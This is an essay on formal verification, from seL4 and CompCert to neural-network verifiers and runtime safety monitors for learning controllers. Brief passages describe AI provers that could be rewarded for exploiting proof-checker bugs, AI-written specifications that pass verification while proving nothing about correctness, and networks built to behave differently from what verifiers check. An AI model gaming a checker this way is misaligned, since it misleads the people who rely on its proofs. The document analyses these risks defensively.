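That is about 27 lines of proof for each verified line of code. Roughly 12 of the 25 person-years went into verifying the kernel itself, and most of the rest into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. The proofs have since grown to nearly a million lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, and now cover confidentiality as well as correct operation. For 64-bit Arm processors, the seL4 Foundation reports a proof that, under stated assumptions, the kernel stops one application from learning another's information without authorisation.

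Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, describes the kernel as "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)" in an article for a reliability magazine (2026). He cites a rule of thumb that ordinary code has 1 to 3 bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a kernel the size of seL4 would have 9 to 26 bugs.

However, mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. At seL4's original rate, verifying just 10 million lines would take about 33,000 person-years. The amount of work required explains why Mainzer conceded that proof assistants had few practical uses.

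### What users must still trust

A system's trusted computing base consists of the parts that must be correct for a proof to be meaningful. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides these parts into formal models, components that have no formal model, and the tools that check the proof. CompCert's record gives some idea of which of them cause problems.

Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert errors caused by Coq's kernel or by extraction, though they note that academics devote much of their attention to these.

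The models have been less reliable. CompCert's proof relies on a handwritten mathematical description of each processor. One such description omitted the limit on the size of a number in an instruction, so the compiler could produce instructions that the processor doesn't have, although the assembler, a separate program, rejected them. CompCert also assumes that a request for memory always succeeds, but on a real computer it can fail. Monniaux and Boulmé know of no optimisation that exploits this assumption, but in theory an optimisation could delete a programmer's check for running out of memory and the proof would still be valid.

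Most of the errors came from unproved code in the last stage, which expands and prints the final instructions. A mistake in the routine that copies blocks of memory made CompCert produce wrong code without warning on four processor families. Framatome's programs constantly copy memory to carry signals between blocks. Berard and Kreckel have now written a proved version of this step, which should make the programs faster and shorten the list of things to trust.

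Hardware projects have similar lists of what users must trust. *Granite* (2026) describes a processor verified in Rocq. Its users don't have to trust the processor design, but they do have to trust about 700 lines specifying what the instructions should do and what information they are allowed to leak, models of the memory and the outside world, the Rocq kernel, and the program that prints the circuit in a standard hardware language. A careful engineer can read 700 lines, but she might not notice if one were missing.

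### The three accidents

A proof could have prevented each of the three disasters that Mainzer cites only if the specification was right and the code violated it. The investigations suggest that this was true of one of them.

Therac-25 fits best. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation in 1993, traced the overdoses to at least two programming errors. If an operator corrected a prescription quickly enough, one part of the program did not register the change, and the machine could fire its strong beam without the parts that spread it out. In another accident, a counter that could hold only 256 values rolled over to zero, which caused the program to skip a safety check. Any sensible specification would have forbidden firing the strong beam without those parts, and an attempted proof would have failed at both errors if it covered the timing of the operator's edits.

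But the manufacturer of the Therac-25 had written only a sparse specification, and its safety analysis excluded software errors. It had also removed the hardware interlocks used in the earlier Therac-20, whose software contained a similar error but injured no one. A simple mechanical interlock would have saved the patients and cost less than a proof.

**Ariane 5** is a mixed case. The official inquiry board, chaired by Jacques-Louis Lions, found that the rocket's navigation unit failed when it converted a number related to horizontal speed to 16 bits, which were too few to hold it. The unit then shut down, as its specification required after any such error. Its backup had failed in the same way moments before. The software came from Ariane 4, where the number had always fit, and engineers had deliberately left this conversion unprotected. The unit's specification did not include Ariane 5's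 faster flight path.

Proving that the number always fits would have required an upper limit on horizontal speed. If the engineers had used Ariane 4's limit, the proof would have succeeded and the rocket would still have been lost. A limit based on Ariane 5's flight path would have made the proof fail, which would have alerted them to the problem. A proof would have helped mainly because somebody would have had to write the limit down, and a colleague might then have questioned it.

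The 737 Max gives the least support. Boeing had added a function called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the aircraft climbing too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. In both crashes, which killed 346 people, that sensor gave a false reading and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators of the first crash criticised the reliance on a single sensor and Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, but did not find that the code had departed from its requirements. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented either crash.

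Someone could have tried to prove a different statement, that no single faulty sensor can force the aircraft into a dive. The proof would have failed because MCAS relied on one sensor. But engineers who thought to require this proof would probably have already connected MCAS to the aircraft's second sensor.

### Proofs and code written by AI

Cost is becoming a weaker objection to certifying programs, because AI systems can now write many of the proofs. Proof assistants suit this work well because the kernel checks the finished proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

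In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave language models formal specifications and asked for code with a proof that it meets them. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, where an automatic prover fills in most of the proof steps, 44% in Verus, a similar tool for Rust, and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the tools don't explain all of the differences in success rate. Models from late 2026 would probably score higher than these 2025 models.

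Bursuc and colleagues report that models' success rate on an older Dafny test rose from 68% to 96% in a year. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that 96% is the share of tasks that at least one model solved, and that the best single model reached about 89%. The models only had to restore missing hints to programs that already had a specification. Many tasks in this field are also very small. *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) puts the average task in earlier Dafny collections at 19 lines.

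The results look much worse when the AI system also has to write the specification. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on simple programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for one standard problem set. Of those, 94.7% stated no condition on the result, so Dafny had checked properties such as whether the program terminates, but not whether its answers were right. Only 1.9% had a condition that referred to a separately written specification.

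Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the method's designers never intended to prove the answers correct. A condition can also be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so 1.9% is not the share of worthwhile proofs. But anyone who read only "99.1% verified" would completely misunderstand the result.

Vempaty and colleagues required every program in their system to have a proved condition that refers to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11% and 15% of the resulting programs still failed tests withheld from the system. If the tools and tests were sound, the specifications for those programs must have been wrong or incomplete. In the paper's example, the specification for a maximum function requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 provably satisfies this specification but gives the wrong answer for the list 5, 3, 7.

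Given a problem in plain English, the system produced verified Rust code that passed in 7.8% of attempts on a harder benchmark. The best previously published figure was 5.5%, for GPT-5.5, though the two systems worked under different conditions.

AI-written proofs should therefore save the most work where a good specification already exists. A new optimisation for CompCert is an ideal case, because every optimisation must meet the same requirement, that it doesn't change the program's behaviour. Adding features to a verified operating system kernel is nearly as good. For new kinds of software, people still have to work out what they want and check that the formal specification expresses it. An AI system can draft that specification too, but a proof assistant can't check that it matches what people intended.

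Letting AI systems write the proofs also makes bugs in the proof assistant's kernel a greater concern. Monniaux and Boulmé discount such bugs in Coq because CompCert's developers would not exploit one on purpose and are unlikely to do so by accident. But training a model by rewarding every proof that the kernel accepts would also reward proofs that exploit a kernel bug. A second, independently written checker would reduce this risk.

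Testing can catch some bad specifications. One technique is to turn the specification into a program and run it on answers known to be wrong. If it accepts 0 as the maximum of 5, 3 and 7, the specification needs another clause. This catches only the mistakes that somebody thinks to test for, a limitation that proof was supposed to remove. It is still better than testing the code alone, because a specification is often much shorter than the program and changes less often. For MCAS, the check would have helped only if someone had included a broken sensor among the test cases.

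## Proving properties of a neural network

Mainzer hopes that neural networks can be certified by modelling them as automata in Coq, as the network switch was. Researchers now prove statements about trained networks, but with other methods. For image-recognition networks, most proofs concern tiny changes to a single picture, because nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like.

### Networks as automata

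A network of on/off neurons with whole-number weights is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of states. A network that feeds its outputs back in as inputs and has fractions as weights can compute anything that a Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, can compute. Mainzer says that an extended Coq could handle weights that are arbitrary real numbers, but no digital computer can store such weights.

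The equivalences are established results, but they do little to show that a network's properties can be proved in practice. A set of n on/off neurons can be in up to 2ⁿ states, so 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. That is too many to check one at a time, unlike the three states of the switch's timing module. For networks equivalent to Turing machines, the equivalence even counts against a general method, since no program can decide for every Turing machine whether it will ever produce a forbidden output.

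A proof can cover many states at once, so the number of states is not a fatal problem. The missing specification is more serious, because the switch proof needed automata for both the actual and the desired behaviour, and translating a network produces only the first. If a pedestrian detector misses people in dark coats, the equivalent automaton misses them too, and Coq would have no specification to compare it with.

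### Bounding the output

Today's verifiers take a trained network, a region of possible inputs and a condition on the output. They try either to prove that the output meets the condition for every input in the region or to find a counterexample. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true.

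Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Here is a network small enough to verify by hand, with two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

**Interval bounds** take the least computation. The verifier works out the smallest and largest value of each quantity in turn. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This doesn't prove the claim, because the calculation allows h₁ and h₂ to equal 1 together, even though h₁ = 1 requires x₂ = 0 and h₂ = 1 requires x₂ = 1. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that such methods can make "stupid mistakes", though they work well in practice.

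**Linear bounds** keep track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. For z between −1 and 1, the straight line (z + 1)/2 never lies below ReLU(z). Therefore

- h₁ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2
- h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2
- y ≤ x₁ + ½ ≤ 1.5

The x₂ terms cancel, leaving an upper bound exactly equal to the claimed limit, which proves the claim. The same bounds could not prove that y ≤ 1.4. Verifiers use various shapes to enclose the possible values, and *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) compares the common ones, from boxes to polyhedra. Tighter shapes generally take longer to compute.

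**Case splitting** gives the exact answer. Each ReLU is either on and passes its input through, or off and outputs 0. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network is a linear formula.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 |
| x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 0 | x₁ − x₂ | 1 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 | 0 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 |
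| x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The true range of y is 0 to 1, which proves the claim comfortably.

A good verifier combines bounds with splitting to reduce the number of cases it must consider. To prove that y ≤ 1, it could split on h₁ first. Where x₁ ≤ x₂, h₁ is 0 and interval bounds give y ≤ 1, so the verifier doesn't have to treat the last two rows of the table separately. Only the other half, where x₁ > x₂, needs a second split. This method is called branch and bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools combine it with linear bounds computed on graphics processors.

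### Why the exact problem is hard

Each unit that could be either on or off may double the number of cases to check. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. No known method quickly solves every instance of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for thousands of others.

The reason is that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. In the puzzle called 3-SAT, one has to find true or false values that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c". It is a standard NP-complete problem, and this is one way to turn it into a network:

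1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
2. For the clause "a or b or not c", add the unit ReLU(c − a − b). When all the inputs are 0 or 1, it outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
3. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these units, so that y₁ reaches 1 only if every clause is true.
4. Rule out in-between inputs. The quantity ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Let y₂ be the sum of this quantity over all the inputs.

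The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such an input exists could solve every puzzle of this kind quickly.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, however. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition that included 100 networks made from such puzzles, with up to 100 variables each. Four of the tools solved all of them.

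### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs every tool on hardware of equal cost, with a time limit for each question. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 25 sets of questions. The competition grew to 30 sets in 2026, with 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182.

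Verification has become much faster on the field's oldest test, ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons, which gives about 10⁹⁰ possible on/off patterns, far too many to check one by one. When researchers first verified these networks, checking a property took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties within a limit of 116 seconds per property, and the winning tool often needed only about two seconds. Of the 186 properties, 47 were false.

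These are the winner's results on some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier for 200 kinds of object | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
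| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGG-16, which dates from 2014, is the largest network in the competition. Deployed models can be much larger. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, though. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves most of the network's units fixed on or off. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, yet the winner failed to answer more than a third of the questions about them. Transformers, which today's language models also use, contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The competition's versions have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of their test pictures correctly.

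The traffic-sign results are the most worrying for carmakers. No tool proved any property, mainly because most of the properties were false. The most accurate of the three networks classifies 96% of German test signs correctly, but ordinary test accuracy doesn't show whether small changes to a picture can alter the result. The winning tool found such a change for 36 of the 45 properties.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for six such networks, some trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Ordinary networks can classify well over 95% of these photographs correctly. One of the specially trained networks classified 84% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that no change of up to 2/255 in any pixel value would alter the correct answer. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures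 for a similar network were 57% and 35%. A car maker might have to choose between an accurate detector and a less accurate one with proofs of robustness.

### Whether to believe a verifier

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. A claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check, and VNN-COMP does not yet require tools to supply a proof. The organisers can catch a false claim only if they know the answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample.

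SobolBox, one of the competition's entrants, searches for inputs that give extreme outputs. If none of them breaks the condition, it reports the property as true without proving it. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still got full marks on two sets totalling 92 questions, including 79 properties that it declared true. The organisers penalised it only twice in the whole competition. The competition's scores therefore do not always distinguish careful testing from proof.

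The verifier ACT reported that all 200 vision-transformer properties were true, while the competition's winner could prove only 123. The people who set these properties had already removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so a false claim would probably go unnoticed. The organisers penalised ACT ten times on other questions for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Its perfect score on transformers may be a real advance, but these results are not enough to confirm it.

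Even a verifier without bugs usually proves properties of an idealised network that uses real numbers, whereas computers round. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, but 1 in double precision. A safety condition requiring the result to be at least 0.5 would therefore fail in single precision and hold in double precision. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in either format. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next.

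Careful verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but Szász and colleagues point out that this protects only the proof about the idealised network, which computes with real numbers. They proved that a method can correctly bound this network's output and still miss an output that the deployed network produces. They also built networks that behaved differently once deployed, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results for them.

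An engineer can allow for accidental rounding errors by proving a stricter bound than she needs, such as y ≤ 1.4 when she needs only y ≤ 1.5. This margin does not protect her against someone who builds the network to deceive, because the deployed network's behaviour can then differ from the idealised network's by any amount. She could instead verify the actual program, including its rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that tools for checking real code work poorly on large networks, while verifiers of idealised networks can handle more than a million neurons.

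**Certified proof checkers** guard against errors in the verifier. The verifier writes out its argument as a certificate, and a much simpler program checks it. For the small network above, a certificate that y ≤ 1 would list the cases and give the inequalities that settle each one. In the first row of the table, y = 2x₁ − 1 and x₁ ≤ 1 together give y ≤ 1. The checker can use exact fractions to confirm that the cases cover every input and that the inequalities prove y ≤ 1 in each case. Programmers can prove such a small program correct in a proof assistant, so nobody needs to trust the verifier.

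This would be especially useful for Vibecheck, which came second in the competition with 3,108 questions settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University developed it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues name compulsory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. However, a certificate grows with the number of cases, so the hardest proofs would also take the longest to check.

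A proof about a neural network applies only to the network as described to the checker. In *TorchLean*, George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out that developers usually train a network in one program, export it to another format and verify the exported copy. If the two programs handle the edges of an image differently, the certificate covers a different network from the one in use. TorchLean addresses this by defining the network once, in Lean, and using that definition for training, running and verifying it. The definition can use exact real numbers, 32-bit rounded numbers or intervals. Lean also checks certificates from outside verifiers against this definition.

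TorchLean uses fast graphics-processor code for many operations, which George and colleagues label as unproved. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) cites another approach, a program for certifying robustness that has itself been proved correct.

### Proofs about training

A developer might hope to verify the program that trains networks instead of verifying each network. In 2017 Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill built Certigrad, a machine-learning system in Lean, and proved that it correctly computes gradients, which the training program uses to adjust each parameter. A mistake in this calculation can be hard to notice because the network may still learn, but less well.

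George and colleagues have since proved a similar result in the current version of Lean. Their program computes the correct derivatives for any network made of the operations it supports, provided that the rule for each operation is correct. This one theorem covers all such networks, whatever their size, so it avoids the explosion of cases.

However, correct training code does not guarantee a safe network. A verified training program would still have taught de Haan and colleagues' hypothetical car to brake when its brake light is on.

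MLCert, which Alexander Bagnall and Gordon Stewart presented in 2019, tackles a different question, how well a trained network will do on new data. They used Coq to prove generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can be on new data than on its training examples. A simple bound of this kind applies to a network whose parameters take up b bits in total, trained on n independent examples from one distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, its true error rate is no more than ε above its error rate in training, where

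ε = √[(b ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

The bound includes the term b ln 2 because it has to allow for all 2ᵇ networks that training could have produced. With 60,000 examples, 2,000 bits and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.11, so a network with a 3% error rate in training has an error rate of at most about 14% on new data. A network the size of one in ACAS Xu, with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each, would have an ε of 1.55. The theorem would still be true, but it would be useless because no error rate can exceed 1. More sophisticated bounds can be tighter, but a distribution shift undermines all of them.

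Such a bound also gives no guarantee for any particular input. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) contrasts statistical learning with exact learning, which requires the right answer for every input. An exact learner would therefore do well under any distribution shift that leaves the right answers unchanged. György and colleagues want AI systems to reach this standard in logical reasoning, where clear rules determine the right answers. They accept that exact learning is impossible in general for tasks such as image recognition, where only the data define the solution.

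### The missing specification for perception

The same difficulty affects proofs about networks. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) think it is hard, and perhaps impossible, to write a specification for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. A formal definition would have to determine, for every possible array of pixel values, whether it shows a person.

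Researchers get round the problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. They assume that very small changes leave the label correct, and try to prove that the network's answer stays the same. This property is called local robustness. For a picture x* and a maximum change ε, the network must give the same label to x* and to every picture x whose pixel values each differ from those of x* by at most ε. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* observed that most work in the field concerned properties of this kind.

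A proof of local robustness covers an enormous number of pictures, but to a person they would all look the same. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 values, and changing each by at most one step of brightness gives up to 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁶, pictures. If a pedestrian in the picture took one step to the left, the values would change by far more than the proof covers. One set of questions in VNN-COMP allows the camera to move, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

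Robustness also doesn't guarantee correctness. A network that labels every image a pedestrian is perfectly robust. The proof has to start from a correctly labelled image, and it doesn't cover images that nobody has labelled.

Some researchers use another network to help define the task. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of 21 questions in which a generator network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier tries to prove that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. This is much closer to what a driver cares about, and the best tools settled 20 of the questions, proving 8 and finding counterexamples to 12. But the proofs cover only scenes that the generator can draw, so they don't apply to a lorry on its side if the generator never learned to draw one.

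Researchers have tried something similar with language. They took sentences such as requests for medical advice, reworded each in many ways, converted the versions to lists of 30 numbers and drew a box around each sentence's lists. A small network had to classify every point in a box the same way. The winning tool proved this for 418 boxes and refuted it for 662. It is hard to say how bad that result is, because a point in the box need not correspond to any sentence, and a rewording that nobody thought of may fall outside it.

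Specifications are much easier to write when the inputs already have a meaning. The inputs to an ACAS Xu network are quantities such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers can require that it never reports "clear of conflict" when an aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long an aircraft part will last, along with properties they should satisfy. For example, certain changes in the sensor readings may only move the prediction in one direction. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about these networks. Engineers could write similar specifications for the networks that plan a car's route or control its speed, but those networks depend on a camera network that has no such specification.

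Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. A rule that a moving car must keep a minimum distance from every object is easy to state and does not have to define a pedestrian. A proof that the car obeys this rule must still assume something about what the sensors detect, since the car cannot keep its distance from an object they have missed. But developers can enforce such a rule from outside the network, with a separate program simple enough to prove correct.

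## Proving a safety rule around an unverified learner

Developers can prove a safety property of a self-driving car without verifying the network that drives it. They model the car's motion, work out which actions are safe in that model, and prove that a car taking only those actions never hits an obstacle. While the car drives, a runtime monitor checks each action the network proposes and replaces any that isn't safe in the model. The proof doesn't depend on the network's size or how it works, but it does assume that the motion model is accurate, and a wet road can make the model wrong.

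### The braking rule

Suppose a car is driving straight at a stationary obstacle d metres ahead, at speed v. At least once every ε seconds its controller chooses between braking at b and accelerating at A. If it accelerates, it may have no chance to change its mind until the cycle ends, when it will be closer and faster. It may therefore accelerate only if

d ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the distance the car needs to stop from its present speed. The last bracket is the distance it covers during the cycle, and the factor A/b adds the braking distance needed for the speed gained in that time. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a cycle of half a second, the two terms are 40 m and 14.35 m, so the car needs 54.35 m in total.

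André Platzer, a computer scientist now at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, developed differential dynamic logic to prove statements about machines that combine computation with continuous motion. In this logic, [α]φ means that φ is true after every possible run of the program α. The car's program has two parts:

- ctrl: a := −b ∪ (?rule; a := A)
- plant: d′ = −v, v′ = a, for at most ε seconds and only while v ≥ 0

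The sign ∪ stands for a free choice, and "?rule" lets a run continue only if the braking rule holds. The plant is a pair of differential equations, in which the distance shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate a. For positive b, A and ε, the statement to prove is

v² ≤ 2bd → [(ctrl; plant)*] d ≥ 0

The star repeats both parts any number of times, so a car that starts with room to stop never passes the obstacle, no matter how long it drives or what its controller chooses.

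Like the network-switch proof, this proof uses a condition that holds at the start and that every cycle preserves, here called a loop invariant. For the car, the invariant is v² ≤ 2bd, which means the car could still stop in time by braking.

1. The invariant holds at the start by assumption.
2. If the car brakes for t seconds, it covers vt − bt²/2 metres. Its stopping distance v²/(2b) shrinks by exactly the same amount, so it still has room.
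3. If the car accelerates for t seconds, its speed becomes v + At and the distance left is d − vt − At²/2. It has room to stop if (v + At)²/(2b) is no more than that distance. Rearranging this gives the braking rule with t in place of ε. The required distance grows with t, so a car that meets the rule for the full cycle has room to stop at every moment within it.
4. Since v² is never negative, the invariant implies d ≥ 0.

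KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that Platzer's group built for this logic, checks such proofs mechanically. Like Rocq, it relies on a small trusted core. Platzer told Creighton (2018), in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, that the core had about 2,000 lines of code, whereas users of the previous version had to trust all 66,000.

### Choosing among the safe actions

A car that always braked would satisfy the rule but never reach its destination. The proof does not determine which safe action is best, but the network can learn this from experience, for instance by balancing speed against comfort.

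The tool ModelPlex turns the proved formula into a controller monitor, an arithmetic check of whether the proof covers a proposed action. For the car, the check passes if the action is to brake or if the braking rule holds. A companion tool, VeriPhy, generates code for the monitor, with a proof that also covers the computer's rounding.

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes two ways to use the monitor while driving. Suppose the car above can also coast, which requires 50 m by the same formula with A = 0, and the obstacle is 52 m away. The network rates accelerating at 60%, coasting at 30% and braking at 10%. A plain monitor rejects the acceleration and brakes. A shield is just as safe but interferes less, because it takes the network's highest-rated action among those that pass the monitor's check, which here is coasting.

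### A wet road

The proof holds for every positive value of b, but the monitor needs a specific one. Suppose it uses 5 m/s² and rain has cut the true value to 4 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s with an obstacle 54.35 m ahead just meets the rule, so the monitor lets it accelerate. Half a second later, it is travelling at 21 m/s with 44.1 m left. That is just enough distance to stop on a dry road, but on the wet road the car needs 55.1 m, so it hits the obstacle at 9.4 m/s (about 34 km/h). With the correct value of b, the rule would have required about 65.4 m before letting the car accelerate.

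The theorem still holds for a car whose brakes deliver 5 m/s². Even in the rain, this car could have stopped in 50 m if it had braked at once, but the monitor allowed the acceleration that caused the crash.

ModelPlex can also produce a model monitor, which compares the car's actual motion with the equations. After the first half-second of braking, the car is travelling at 19 m/s instead of the 18.5 m/s the equations predict, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then the obstacle is 34.1 m away, but the car needs 45.1 m to stop. The car can keep braking to soften the impact, or it can swerve, which the model does not include. The monitor can detect weak brakes only when the car brakes, so the alarm would have been useful only if the car had already braked in a less critical situation.

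In general, if the model monitor has never raised an alarm, the proof guarantees that the car has been safe so far. After an alarm, it guarantees nothing about the next move unless there is a limit on how far reality can depart from the model. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge this in *Safe AI for CPS*, a 2018 paper on machines controlled by software.

Such a limit can go into the model from the start. They give a version of the rule in which an unknown disturbance adds to or subtracts from the car's acceleration. If the disturbance can reach 1 m/s² in either direction, the car at 20 m/s must allow for accelerating at 3 m/s² and braking at only 4 m/s², so it needs 68.2 m. This covers the wet road, but the car must then keep the extra 14 m on dry roads too.

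Another option is to run several proved models side by side and obey the rules of every model that observations have not excluded. A car with a dry-road and a wet-road model would keep to the wet-road model's 65.4 m until it had braked firmly enough to exclude that model. However, good braking on one stretch of road is poor evidence about an icy bridge a mile further on.

### Reinforcement learning with monitors

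In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that brought higher rewards. Without protection, a car that learned this way would have to crash to learn that crashing is bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses the two monitors to protect the learner during and after training. As long as the model monitor raises no alarm, the learner may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. After an alarm it may try any action, because the proof of the safety rule no longer applies.

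They proved that a learner restricted in this way never reaches an unsafe state if the model is accurate, whatever learning algorithm it uses. They then tried the method on simulated cruise control, where a car must follow another without hitting it or losing it. The baseline was the same simple learning algorithm without monitors. After training, they ran each learned policy from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. The results after 100,000 training steps were:

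| Outcome | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed | 0 | 10,492 |
| Fell too far behind | 12,375 | 2,284 |
| Followed properly | 473 | 72 |

The monitors eliminated crashes, as the theorem guarantees when the simulator matches the model, but the protected car still drove poorly. It lost the car in front from 96% of the starting positions and followed it properly from under 4%. Fulton and Platzer write that it fell behind less often than the unprotected car, but their table shows it falling behind in more than five times as many cases. The unprotected car was a very weak baseline that crashed from 82% of the starting positions, so the experiment can't show how much a competent learner would gain or lose from the monitors.

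They also made the simulator depart from the model by shifting the car's relative position by two units with a probability of 5%. The protected car then crashed from 5 starting positions and the unprotected one from 10,561. When the disturbances were ten times as common, the protected car crashed from 41. A variant that rewarded the learner for returning to conditions the model describes crashed from 34, but the difference could be due to chance. Small departures from the model therefore did little harm in this test, though nobody had proved that this would be the case.

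*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) objected that researchers had used such methods only with simple, finite action spaces, such as a choice between braking and accelerating. It also objected that engineers set the monitors before learning starts and then leave them unchanged. Newer work has dealt with much of this.

### Measuring the brakes while driving

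*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same braking rule, for a train that must stop before a given point, but doesn't assume that anyone knows how well the brakes work. The learner commands any acceleration u within a range, and the train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where θ and φ are unknown. The shield begins with pessimistic limits on both and tightens them as measurements come in.

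Without noise, two measurements would be enough to find θ and φ. If a command of 0 gives an acceleration of −0.2 m/s² and a command of −5 gives −4.2, then θ is 0.8, φ is −0.2 and full braking delivers 4.2 m/s². Real measurements are noisy, so the shield averages several and adds a safety margin. If the measurements are equally informative, the margin is inversely proportional to the square root of their number. Each estimate still has a small chance of being wrong. The shield adds up these chances and stops updating its limits when the total reaches a fixed maximum. The learner may influence which measurements the shield combines, but only before the learner has access to their values. Otherwise, it could select only the readings that make the brakes seem stronger than they are.

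The proof covers every value the limits might take, so nobody has to redo it during the drive. Feng and colleagues guarantee that the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state stays within the budget if the model has the right form.

They compared this adaptive shield with a fixed one, which never updates its limits, and with no shield. The table gives the average score after training, where higher is better, and the average number of crashes during training without a shield:

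| Task | No shield | Fixed shield | Adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train carrying goods over one hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| Train on varied tracks, irregular slopes and low noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| Train on varied tracks, regular slopes and high noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| Robot finding a bridge at night | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
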